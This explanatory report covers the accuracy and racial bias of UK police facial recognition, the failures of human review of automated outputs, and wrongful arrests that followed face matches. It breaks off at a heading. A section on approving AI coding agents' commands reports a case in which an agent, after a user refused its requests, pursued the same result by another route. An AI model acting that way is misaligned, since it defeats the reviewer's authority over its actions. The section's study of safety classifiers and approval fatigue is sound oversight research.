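Most live alerts in London since 2024 appear to have been correct. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports 173 arrests and one false alert in Croydon, which suggests that well under 1% of the pilot's alerts were false. This is probably due in large part to the threshold, the similarity score a match must reach to trigger an alert. Mansfield (2023) tested the force's software for the National Physical Laboratory in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*. Biometric Update's *Met police director says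 live facial recognition beats accuracy expectation* reports the result as about one false alert per 6,000 faces at a threshold of 0.6, and none at 0.64. At one in 6,000, the year's scanning would have produced about 525 false alerts instead of 10.

Fewer than half of the alerts, 962 out of 2,077, led to an arrest (Jacques, 2025, *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report*). The others were not necessarily errors, because watchlists include people such as registered sex offenders, whom officers may stop to check that they are keeping to court-imposed conditions.

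Eight of the 10 people wrongly matched were Black. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* quotes the force as saying that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Ten cases are few, but chance is a poor explanation. Even if half the passers-by had been Black and false alerts had occurred at random, eight or more of the 10 would have been Black only about one time in 18. Black people make up about 14% of London's population, though the local crowds may have been different. A watchlist with many Black people on it would also produce more false matches for Black passers-by, even if the software were equally accurate for everyone. Without figures for the makeup of the crowds and the watchlist, nobody can say how much of the imbalance comes from the software.

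A small number of false matches also makes it hard to show that a system is fair. A professor quoted in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* objected that so few false matches were "a weak statistical basis" for universal claims.

### What the live figures leave out

The largest omission is missed matches. The system does not record them, so the police cannot tell when they have missed someone. The British Transport Police had no correct alerts, which could mean that nobody on its watchlist passed the cameras or that the system missed everyone who did.

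To measure how often live face scanning misses people on a watchlist, testers need to know which of them walked past the cameras. Two tests of the software used by Essex Police met this condition. University of Cambridge researchers sent 188 actors past working police cameras in Chelmsford, and the system identified about half of those on the watchlist (Wilding and Booth, *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*). In the National Physical Laboratory's test, which used video from 2022, the software identified 89%.

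The laboratory's test conditions were easier, with volunteers walking past on bright days under instructions not to look down at their phones. Even so, the share found ranged from 84% to 93% depending on the place and date. If the Metropolitan Police's system found 89% of listed people, its 2,067 correct alerts would imply about 255 misses. If it found half, it would have missed 2,067 people. The force uses different software, so these figures only show how large the unknown number of misses could be.

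The count of false alerts can miss errors too. The force's 2026 log separates "true alerts confirmed" from "true alerts unconfirmed", and in Tottenham Court Road on 27 February two of the 13 alerts were unconfirmed. If officers never establish who someone is, a false alert can remain recorded as true. The number of faces is an estimate, and someone who passes twice may be counted twice.

The log also contains mistakes. It gives the rate for one false alert among 12,308 faces in Uxbridge on 1 October as 0.00008%, when it should be 0.008%. For King's Cross on 16 May, it records three alerts and three arrests but no true alerts. False alerts still appear rare overall, as the log lists at least 17 confirmed ones from more than 280 deployments up to 16 October.

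### Why Essex paused

Essex Police stopped using live face recognition after receiving the Cambridge results, a decision that became public in 2026. The researchers had found that the system was significantly more likely to identify Black participants correctly than participants from other ethnic groups. A Black person on the watchlist was therefore more likely to be caught than a white person on it, an inequality that cannot be seen in a count of false alerts.

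False matches were rare in the study, but four of the six people wrongly matched were Black, compared with a quarter of the participants. The researchers thought this was unlikely to be due to chance alone. Essex Police nevertheless says in *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) that neither study found evidence of disproportionate false identification. That claim is too strong, even though six errors is a small sample.

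Three months later, the National Physical Laboratory also reported the highest share of correct matches among Black men, but the difference was not statistically significant. A threshold of 55 met the laboratory's fairness criteria, but 50 did not when the watchlist held 18,000 images.

The police chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, advised against setting the threshold below 50 without an exceptional need. He also advised against going above 55, because the system would then miss too many dangerous offenders. A threshold of 51 would have identified 1.7% more people, but Taylor doubted this was worth a 0.23% rise in false alarms. Essex chose 55 and said it was ready to resume.

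### The test of the retrospective algorithm

There are no comparable public counts of right and wrong results from retrospective searches. The best evidence is the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), which reports a laboratory test of Cognitec FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, the software used on the Police National Database.

The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, with some police cadets. It searched for them among about 180,000 images, nearly all Metropolitan Police custody photographs. The images were divided equally between Asian, Black and white people and between men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained a photograph of the volunteer. In another 3,914 it did not, so any candidate the search returned was wrong.

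With no threshold, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches. Searches for people who were not in the database were harder. The false positive identification rate, which is the share of those searches that still return at least one candidate, rose steeply as the laboratory lowered the threshold.

| Threshold | Right person returned | False positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black |
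|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% |

At the looser setting of 0.80, searches for Asian and Black people were about 100 times or more as likely as searches for white people to return a wrong candidate. The error rate for white people has a standard error as large as the rate itself, so the exact ratio means little, but the gap is far too wide to be chance. Among Black people, the rate was 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. The rate also varied by age, from 0.1% for people aged 42 and over to 5.2% for people in their twenties.

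A strict threshold also creates inequality between racial groups. At 0.90, the software produced no false positives, but it returned the right person in 98% of searches for Asian people, 91% for white people and 87% for Black people.

The laboratory also estimated who would appear as the top wrong candidate if the people searched for had the same mix of sex and ethnicity as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would be 9% of these candidates, although they account for about 1% of arrests. White men would be 29%, although they account for 69% of arrests. With equal numbers from each group, 34% of searches returned a wrong candidate, compared with 13% with the arrest mix.

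These percentages do not apply directly to police work. The test images were sharp and well framed, and none came from CCTV. Real custody databases also do not hold equal numbers of photographs of each group. If a database has fewer photographs of Black women, a search for a Black woman will compare her image with fewer possible lookalikes.

The national database, however, is about 106 times as large as the test database. Multiplying the 2.7% rate by 106 gives nearly three false candidates per search at a threshold of 0.80. Almost every search for someone not on file would then return at least one candidate, but at the setting police used in 2024, 44% of all searches returned none. Poor images may lower the scores of both right and wrong matches, which would make a given threshold stricter in police use than in the laboratory.

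### Live and retrospective rates have different denominators

The Metropolitan Police's 0.0003% and the laboratory's 2.7% are not directly comparable, so they don't show that retrospective searches are thousands of times less accurate. The live rate is per face that passes a camera, while the retrospective rate is per search and covers only searches for people who are not in the database. The two figures also come from different software and lists of different sizes, and the live figure comes from the street rather than a laboratory.

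It would be fairer to compare how many wrong people each system puts in front of an investigator or street officer in a month, and how many of them the police then act against. The first number is about one for live use in London and unknown for retrospective use. If 56% of 25,000 monthly retrospective searches return candidates, operators receive 14,000 candidate lists. If 1% of those lists led an investigator to the wrong person, that would be 140 people a month. The 1% is illustrative, but no published figure rules it out.

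### Why police may choose a looser threshold

A loose match threshold is much easier to defend in retrospective searches than in live use. An operator at a desk can discard a wrong candidate without the person in the photograph ever knowing, whereas a false alert in the street requires a decision within seconds. But a missed match in a retrospective search is final unless someone searches again, because the operator cannot choose a photograph that the software did not show.

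Suppose an operator runs 1,000 searches, and in half of them the person is in the database. On the laboratory's figures, a threshold of 0.90 would return the right person in about 460 searches and miss about 40, with no false positives among the other 500. Lowering the threshold to 0.80 would find about 35 more people but would also return wrong candidates in about 14 searches. If the operator rejects nine in ten of those, one or two wrong people remain, which many investigators would accept in a murder case to get the extra correct matches.

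Lowering the threshold to 0.70 is much harder to defend, because it would find about four more people but produce wrong candidates in about 150 more searches.

The argument relies entirely on the human check, but the wrong candidates that the software sends to reviewers are those who most resemble the person they are looking for. The check may also not make the results any fairer. If operators wrongly accept the same proportion of false candidates from every group, there will be fewer errors but the same imbalance between groups.

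### The threshold that police raised and lowered again

In September 2024, police chiefs learned from the laboratory's work that the database software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold. Wilding and Boffey use the council's documents to describe what happened next in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*.

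With the higher threshold, the share of searches that returned potential matches fell from 56% to 14%. Police forces complained that they were getting fewer "investigative leads" and that "a once effective tactic" now gave results of limited benefit. The council accepted that the higher threshold had significantly reduced the bias, but reversed the change the following month.

At 25,000 searches a month, raising the threshold would have cut the number of searches that returned candidates from 14,000 to 3,500. That is a large loss of leads, but the figures do not show how many were correct. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 lost only about 7% of correct matches. If the same was true of police images, most of the missing candidates were the wrong people and the forces lost little of value. But the higher threshold may also have hidden many correct matches if blurred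 CCTV stills score lower. Police could have found out by following a sample of searches to their outcomes.

The Home Office replied that it took the findings seriously and had already bought a new algorithm. It also said that people were involved at every step and that no further action was taken unless trained officers had carefully reviewed the results. This answers the worry that software alone decides who becomes a suspect, but the Home Office did not explain in its reply why human review justified going back to a setting with a known bias.

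The Home Office and the council refused to disclose the current threshold, but the Home Office claims in its summary that the operational setting returns the right person in over 99% of searches where that person is in the database. Based on the laboratory's results, that would require a threshold of 0.80 or lower.

The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late November 2025, more than a year after police chiefs did. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

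### The replacement algorithm

The Home Office's Cognitec software is an old version. Cognitec told Biometric Update that later upgrades had improved accuracy and significantly reduced bias (*UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*). The Home Office has chosen to replace the software with an Idemia algorithm, which the National Physical Laboratory (2025) tested on images from the same collection.

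A second Home Office *Summary* (2025) reports that, at some settings, the new algorithm can be highly accurate with no significant demographic variation. The Home Office planned operational tests for early 2026. In November 2026 it announced that forces would be able to roll out the algorithm from 2027.

The result holds only at suitable settings, so the threshold still matters. The Home Office will recommend settings based on the laboratory's work and other evidence, and will monitor accuracy and fairness in use. But police can consider later changes to the national settings "as a matter of operational policy", so they could lower the threshold again if forces want more leads.

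## How well people check a system's output

The police argument for a loose threshold in retrospective searches depends on operators rejecting incorrect candidates. Most plans for prior review also assume that a person will notice an error before it does harm. In experiments, how often people notice errors depends heavily on who they are, what they have already seen and how many other outputs they have to check.

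### Choosing from a candidate list

The Australian Passport Office uses face recognition to find people who apply for a second passport under another name. Staff check a list of the existing passport photographs that most resemble the applicant. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) tested these staff with real passport photographs and an earlier version of the Cognitec software used in the Police National Database. Each list had eight faces, and half the lists included an older photograph of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to decide whether the applicant was in the list and, if so, to pick the right face.

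| Group | People tested | Lists answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport staff who check lists as one of many tasks | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who answered "not there" every time would have scored 50%, so the passport staff could fall below that only by picking many wrong faces. Their score does not make them useless, though, because someone who always answered "not there" would never have caught a fraud.

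Staff who used the system checked about 60 lists a day, yet those with long service were no more accurate than newcomers. Individual scores ranged from 20% to 85%. The specialist examiners missed the applicant about as often as everyone else but picked the wrong face much less often. Avoiding wrong picks matters more in a police search, because they can turn an innocent person into a suspect. The researchers could not tell whether the examiners' training, feedback from colleagues or natural ability made the difference. They recommend choosing staff by testing them on the task.

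A police operator can take far longer than 18 seconds, and the test was harder because the adults' passport photographs were taken nearly ten years apart on average. But passport photographs are much clearer than CCTV stills. Extra time seems to help trained people most. White and colleagues cite research in which examiners' advantage over students was clearest with longer viewing times, so an untrained investigator with an afternoon may do little better than one with a minute.

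People can make face-matching errors even when the person is present. White, Kemp and colleagues found in *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (2014) that passport officers who compared photographs with people standing in front of them accepted 14% of the fraudulent photographs.

### Seeing the machine's answer first

In the candidate-list test, researchers shuffled each list so that participants did not know which face the software had ranked highest. Police operators normally do know, which exposes them to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

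Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers a paper test with 12 pairs of similar-looking faces. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which they believed was the decision of a computer or another person. For each pair, half of the volunteers who saw labels got one label and half got the other, so the labels were wrong half the time. The results exclude 33 volunteers who failed to match or tell apart some very well-known faces.

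| Label | Different people judged to be the same | Same person recognised as the same |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |

The labels did not stop people from looking at the faces. Psychologists measure how well someone can tell two kinds of case apart with a quantity called d′ ("d-prime"):

d′ = z(share of same-person pairs accepted) − z(share of different-person pairs accepted)

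Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. The volunteers' d′ was 1.39 with no label, 1.24 with the label "same person" and 1.38 with "different people", and the margins of error overlapped. The labels did change how similar two faces had to be before a volunteer called them a match.

Volunteers accepted about a third more false matches when they saw a "same person" label than when they saw no label. They had no time limit, so more time would not necessarily remove the effect. Labels from a human had as much influence as labels from a computer, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement than the computer's. If two people have to confirm a match, the second should ideally not know what the first decided.

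Real software is right much more often than these labels were, so following it usually improves a reviewer's score. But the reviewer's job is to catch its errors. Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated AFRS as decision-aids in face matching*, found that people helped by a face recognition system were less accurate than the system alone. Participants missed some of the system's errors and overruled some of its correct decisions.

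People add more when they make their own judgement before seeing the system's. A study that compared forensic examiners with four algorithms got its most accurate results by combining one examiner's answer with the best algorithm's, according to UNSW (2018), where one of the researchers worked. Howard and colleagues similarly suggest having a third person combine the two answers. This takes longer than confirming a suggested match, so it suits a retrospective search much better than an alert in the street.

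The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work, and people with a favourable view of AI also corrected fewer. If a police form lets operators confirm a match with one click but requires a written reason to reject it, they are likely to confirm too many matches.

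### When errors are rare

White and colleagues put the applicant in half of the lists so that they could measure accuracy in a short session. Real fraud is much rarer. They quote an estimate of one passport application in 400, which means that someone who checks 60 lists a day would meet a fraudulent one about every seven working days. They also cite a laboratory study of photo ID checks in which people detected mismatches less well when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches, so real performance may be worse than their results suggest. Mueller (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low-prevalence face identity mismatches*, found that the software helped people detect rare mismatches but could also bias them.

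People can therefore be less effective at checking a more accurate system. If 10% of a system's outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, 2% of outputs are still wrong after review. If a better system gets only 1% of outputs wrong, but reviewers catch only half of the errors because they seldom see one, 0.5% are still wrong after review. In this illustration, the system's error rate falls by a factor of ten, but the error rate after review falls only by a factor of four. About 1 in 208 of London's recent live alerts was wrong, so officers get little practice at rejecting incorrect alerts.

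Rare errors also make poor reviewing hard to spot. When 1% of outputs are wrong, a reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time. White and colleagues suggest slipping known matches into real lists to measure how often staff find them. In police searches, it would be just as useful to slip in lists that contain only wrong candidates and count how often operators pick one.

### From alert to street stop in London

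Laboratory tests leave out radios, crowds and colleagues. In *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial*, Fussey and Murray (2019) analysed 42 real alerts from six trials of live face recognition between June 2018 and February 2019. The police rejected 16 alerts and tried to stop the other 26 people, four of whom disappeared into the crowd. Of the 22 people they stopped, eight were the person on the watchlist and 14 were not.

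The check roughly doubled the chance that a stop was correct, from 19% (8 of 42) to 36% (8 of 22). But the police still stopped the wrong person nearly two times in three. Even if all 16 alerts they rejected were false, they caught only about half of the false alerts (16 of at least 30).

Officers accepted the first seven alerts in the analysis, and six of those were wrong. They did not reject an alert until midway through the third trial. At every briefing, they had heard that an alert alone did not confirm identity, but at one they also heard that the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system". Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene". In the last trial, the policy was to stop the person if officers in the control van disagreed about a match.

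Time pressure made the checking worse. Control staff sometimes radioed a description to officers on the street while still discussing whether the match was credible, and each time the officers tried to stop the person. Placing officers further from the camera gave control staff longer to decide, but also made it easier to lose someone in the crowd.

In the Romford trials, the police gave street officers phones that showed the alerts, partly as a second check on the control room. These officers never overruled a decision to stop someone, but they often overruled a decision not to. In the last trial they decided at least five stops, three of which were of the wrong person. A second reviewer reduces wrong stops only if both reviewers have to agree. If each independently accepts 30% of false alerts, 9% of false alerts will lead to a stop when both must agree, and 51% will when either can decide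 alone.

Officers also misjudged correct alerts. In two of the eight correct matches, an officer in the control van had decided that the alert was wrong, but a colleague stopped the person anyway. The Metropolitan Police has since raised its usual threshold from 0.55 to 0.64 and gets far fewer false alerts, so the proportions from these trials are out of date, though officers still have only seconds to decide.

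### Reviewers, queues and shorter checks

An organisation can estimate how many reviewers it needs from two numbers:

reviewers needed = outputs per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If a company's AI agents propose 240 refunds an hour and each takes three minutes to check properly, the company needs 12 reviewers, plus cover for breaks and busy periods. Eight reviewers can check only 160 an hour. Either the queue grows by 80 an hour, reaching 640 by the end of an eight-hour day, or the reviewers cut each check to two minutes.

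Managers who are short of staff will be tempted to let the checks get shorter rather than let a queue build up. Customers complain about a queue, but nobody outside the company notices a shorter check, and the records still show that a person approved every refund.

In live use, staff may be unable to delay checking an alert, because the passer-by will soon be gone. In the last Romford trial, two alerts arrived about a minute apart, and staff in the control van had no capacity to deal with the second. An officer with one of the phones that received alerts stopped that person, who turned out not to be on the watchlist.

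Retrospective searches put much less strain on staff. If police searches produce 14,000 candidate lists a month, as they did at the looser threshold, spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,300 hours, or the full-time work of about 16 people nationwide. Checking every list a second time would double that. Because so few people are needed, a lack of staff is a weak justification for careless checks.

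Another option is to send reviewers fewer outputs. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares software that refers five of an AI agent's actions to a person each day with software that refers 500. Referring 500 can be less safe, though most people would expect the opposite, because each routine request uses up attention that the reviewer needs for a dangerous one. Referring five is safer only if the software picks the right five, so the organisation has to test what it leaves out.

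### Approving an AI agent's commands

Coding agents offer some of the best evidence on workload because the software records each approval. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests. Anthropic's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

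Even careful users would approve most commands, since most are harmless. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them for approval. A plan requires one decision about what the user wants, whereas a command may be hard to understand and one of hundreds in a day. To avoid approval requests, 62% of users had either switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

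Anthropic tested whether people would notice a dangerous request. It paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more requests. A classifier (a separate AI model that checks each command before it runs) blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 89.6%.

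Anthropic sells the product and ran the study. The testers also worked in a test environment, where a deleted database would not have harmed them, and people may take more care with their own systems. Low stakes do not explain why the testers got worse at checking as a session went on, because the stakes were just as low at the start.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the classifier the default on several of its plans, in place of most approval requests. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In an earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had wanted, the classifier missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

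Some coding tools let users approve an action once or for a whole session, according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners. The study warns developers not to treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because it may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. Refusing a request can also fail to stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests, and the agent carried on with a different approach. A refusal gives the reviewer real authority only if it also stops the agent from pursuing the same result by other means.

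Some requests for approval don't give users enough information to judge the action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request did not make clear what the action would do to the user's files. For example, approving the routine-looking command "python3 setup.py" allows the agent to run whatever that script contains.

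Fewer requests do not necessarily make people more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which one group wrote rules in advance for what an agent could do, what it could never do and when it had to ask. This group saw fewer requests for actions that went too far than people using the other designs, but approved more of them. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, users had personally approved 133.

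### Whether oversight rules legitimise flawed systems

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, thinks findings like these undermine the common requirement that people oversee such algorithms. Green surveyed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) and identified two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the checking the policies require. Second, because a human check sounds reassuring, the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial systems. If something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame the frontline employee who approved the output, even if that employee had little chance of catching the error.

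The Home Office's appeal to human review in defence of the loosened police threshold fits this argument well.

Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency proposes. The public would then have a say before the agency could adopt the algorithm, so the main check would come before the system produced any output.

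People may review badly because organisations give them badly designed work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) examines how interface and job design can support the person overseeing a system. For AI agents, *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes approval requests that restate what the user asked for, apply only to the exact action shown, explain what that action will lead to when combined with earlier steps, and include claims the user can check. In *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026), Sun, Yan and colleagues built a method that picks out an agent's most consequential decisions and links each to the evidence. The method improved results in most of their tests, but those tests measured AI monitors rather than human reviewers.

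The experiments partly support this reply. Specialist examiners did much better than ordinary staff, and users questioned plans far more often than commands, so review can work in some conditions. But a better interface cannot make up for a lack of time. Green said in an interview quoted by Hindi (2025), in *Green*, that human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review.

A new design also needs testing before anyone relies on it. *VITAL* (2026), a framework for AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control and calls for direct evaluation of its timing, effectiveness and ways of failing. This is close to Green's demand for evidence. But when the evidence is poor, Green would keep the system out of use, while others would try to improve the review.

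### When later review is more accurate

Only a review done before anyone acts on an output can prevent an error from having any effect, but the reviewer often has to work from the same poor image or incomplete log as the system. Later review can be more accurate because acting on an output often produces new evidence. In the London trials, officers who compared photographs accepted 14 wrong matches, which identity checks in the street then exposed. The checks also showed that one correctly matched person was no longer wanted, which officers could not have learned by comparing faces.

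Some faults, such as the racial bias in the police software, can be seen only by comparing many outputs. A programmer may learn more by testing an agent's finished code and comparing it with the previous version than by approving each command. Anthropic's classifier does not check edits inside a project's folder, partly because users can review them afterwards in the version history.

When an effect is easy to reverse, it can make sense to act first and have reviewers check a sample of the results carefully afterwards. This works only if the sample includes outputs that nobody has complained about, because the people affected don't always know about the decision. Someone the police stop by mistake can say so at once, but a customer may never learn that software rejected their application.

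Reviewing output afterwards is too late if the effect is irreversible or if harm builds up faster than people can investigate, as it did at Citigroup in 2022. In such cases, a reviewer who checks output before it takes effect and catches only half the errors still prevents harm that a perfect later review could not. If catching half is not enough, the organisation also needs an automatic limit, or should not let the system take the action.

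## What a wrong face match does to the person matched

A wrong face match does little harm until someone acts on it. After that, the harm depends mostly on how long someone takes to notice the mistake and what the police have done to the person by then. A live match brings the person and the police together within minutes. A retrospective match may pass through several offices before anyone meets the person, and by then the police may have a warrant.

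### Two British cases, from match to release

On 23 February 2024, a live police camera near London Bridge matched Shaun Thompson, a volunteer community worker, to a photograph of his brother, who was on the watchlist. Officers stopped Thompson, questioned him and asked him to prove who he was. When he declined to give fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a judgment that rejected his challenge to the Metropolitan Police's policy. Thompson says the stop took about 30 minutes. It left him distressed and afraid of another wrong match.

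Comparing the man's face with the photograph of his brother was unlikely to clear him, since brothers often look alike. Proof of his name could clear him, and officers could ask for it on the spot. Even so, establishing that he was not his brother took half an hour, which is a long time for such a check.

Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, did not get that kind of early check. Thames Valley Police searched the national database for the man in footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, and the software returned Choudhury as a possible match. He had never been to Milton Keynes. Police arrested him at his home in Southampton on 8 January 2026, according to *Automated facial recognition software*, a note from Doughty Street Chambers, whose barristers are acting for him. They held him for nearly ten hours and released him at 2am.

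Choudhury told Liberty Investigates that the man in the footage looked about 18 and had no beard, unlike him. He says officers at the Hampshire police station laughed when he asked whether the picture looked anything like him. He also says the Thames Valley officers who came to interview him already knew from the pictures that he was not the suspect. If so, he may have spent much of the ten hours waiting for someone who could act on a difference that was obvious from the pictures.

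Thames Valley Police apologised for Choudhury's distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful. It said the arrest rested on the investigating officers' own visual assessment, made after the match, which means people reviewed the match and accepted it before it took effect. The force also admitted to him that bias in the software might have played a part, but an officer saw no need to raise the case for wider learning because face recognition was already under strategic review. Choudhury is claiming damages.

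A longer detention of this kind in Britain lasted 13 hours. South Wales Police wrongly arrested a Black man after a face match and later paid him damages.

### Months in a US jail

US marshals arrested Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother, at gunpoint in Tennessee on 14 July 2025 while she was looking after four young children. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, believed she had used a fake army ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks there. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail before officers took her to North Dakota, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She went free on Christmas Eve, after her lawyer produced bank records showing she had been in Tennessee at the time of the thefts.

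News reports differ on how long she was in jail. Sottile's *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman* gives "more than five months", while TechSpot and ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) give six months. The dates of her arrest and release are 163 days apart, or about five months and ten days. Because she couldn't pay her bills from jail, she lost her home, her car and her dog.

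Lipps is suing Fargo and one of its detectives for $10 million. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not match the physical description of the woman on camera, and that he or she failed to disclose that the software had searched with the photograph on the fake ID, not a picture from the bank's cameras. If that is true, the police may not have searched for the thief's face. The legal information site FindLaw reports that Fargo's police chief maintains the charges had a stronger basis than the match alone. That basis included a detective's judgement that Lipps resembled the suspect in her features, build and hairstyle.

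### What the Osorio ruling decided

ID Tech reports that in November 2026 Judge S. Chad Meredith allowed Alain Vizcay Osorio to proceed with a lawsuit over his arrest for cheque fraud in Florence, Kentucky. Meredith ruled that the US Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also refused, at this stage, to give the detective qualified immunity, which protects US officials from lawsuits unless they broke clearly established law. Meredith saw "good reason" to think that the detective would not have got a warrant if he had fully explained how he came to suspect Osorio.

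The ruling does not establish that the detective did anything wrong. On a motion to dismiss, a judge normally assumes that the facts in the complaint are true and asks whether the conduct described would break the law. The arrest and the dropped charges are matters of record. Osorio still has to prove that the detective relied on the match alone and did not investigate it properly, which the detective denies.

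### How a lead becomes an arrest

Robert Dillon's case provides the most detailed account of the steps between a match and an arrest. Dillon, a crab fisherman from Fort Myers, Florida, is suing with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) over his arrest in 2024. The account below comes from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so it is one side's version.

In November 2023, a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from Dillon's home, tried to persuade a girl under 12 to leave with him. The table shows what each person in the chain allegedly knew or could have found out, and what they passed on.

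| Person | What they knew or could find out | What they passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol officer | What the original footage showed | Phone photographs of a screen playing the footage, with the man's face turned and partly in shadow |
| Sergeant in another agency, who ran the search | The quality of the image, any other candidates and their scores | An email reporting "a 93% match on facial features" |
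| Investigator | Dillon's denial, his facial scar and where he lived; no sighting of his vehicles in the area | A warrant request with the 93% figure and a witness's identification, but none of the evidence in Dillon's favour |
| Judge | What the request contained | A warrant |
| Arresting deputy | The warrant | Dillon, to the jail |

Each person who handled the match had less reason to doubt it than the person before. The 93% was a similarity score, though it looked like a probability. Florida's shared face database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in a million images of other people scored 93% or higher against the picture from the restaurant, a search of the whole database would find about 38 such images.

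The restaurant's manager then seemed to confirm the match. An officer showed her photographs of Dillon and five other men, and she was "100%" sure that Dillon was the customer. But the software had picked Dillon because he resembled the customer, whereas police normally choose the other faces in a lineup because they resemble the suspect. The lineup therefore repeated the software's comparison, using the manager's memory from more than two months earlier.

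A witness's identification is weaker evidence when the software may have picked out an innocent lookalike. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 50% chance that the software has found the offender, and that witnesses pick the real offender from a lineup 80% of the time. If they would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, an identification raises the chance that the suspect is the offender to 89%. If an innocent suspect would be a close lookalike whom they would pick 60% of the time, it raises the chance only to 57%.

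The police had more than eight months to discover the mistake. The match arrived on 15 December 2023, and the deputy arrested Dillon on 26 August 2024. The case record has no entries for more than six months of that period.

The investigator phoned Dillon on the day of the match. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose, but the investigator replied that he was convinced it was Dillon. When Dillon rang the police department to check, the person who answered thought the call sounded like a scam. An early conversation can clear up a mistake only if someone follows up what the suspect says. In Lipps's case, nobody from the Fargo police contacted her before her arrest, according to PPC Land's *AI facial recognition locked up the wrong woman for 5 months*.

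When a suspect can first protest in person, the officer present may know nothing about the match. Dillon's wife told the deputy that her husband had never been to the city. The deputy answered that it wasn't his agency's investigation and that "it's all Jacksonville". An officer who doubts a live alert can let the person go, but an officer with a warrant is carrying out a decision a judge has already made.

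Sometimes even senior police do not know where a match came from. Fargo's police chief first believed that the match in Lipps's case had come from a state system. In March 2026, eight months after the arrest, he learned that a neighbouring force's software had produced it, according to MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports him saying that his department "would not have allowed" the software's use.

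Police can also leave face recognition out of their paperwork. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* warns of reports in which officers write only that they "identified" a suspect after reviewing footage. According to the ACLU of Ohio, a face recognition search in a Cleveland murder case returned "multiple photos of multiple people", but police did not tell the judge who issued a search warrant that they had used the technology. That match is not known to have been wrong, but the omission still matters because a judge who doesn't know about the method cannot question it.

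### Why "investigative lead only" policies fail

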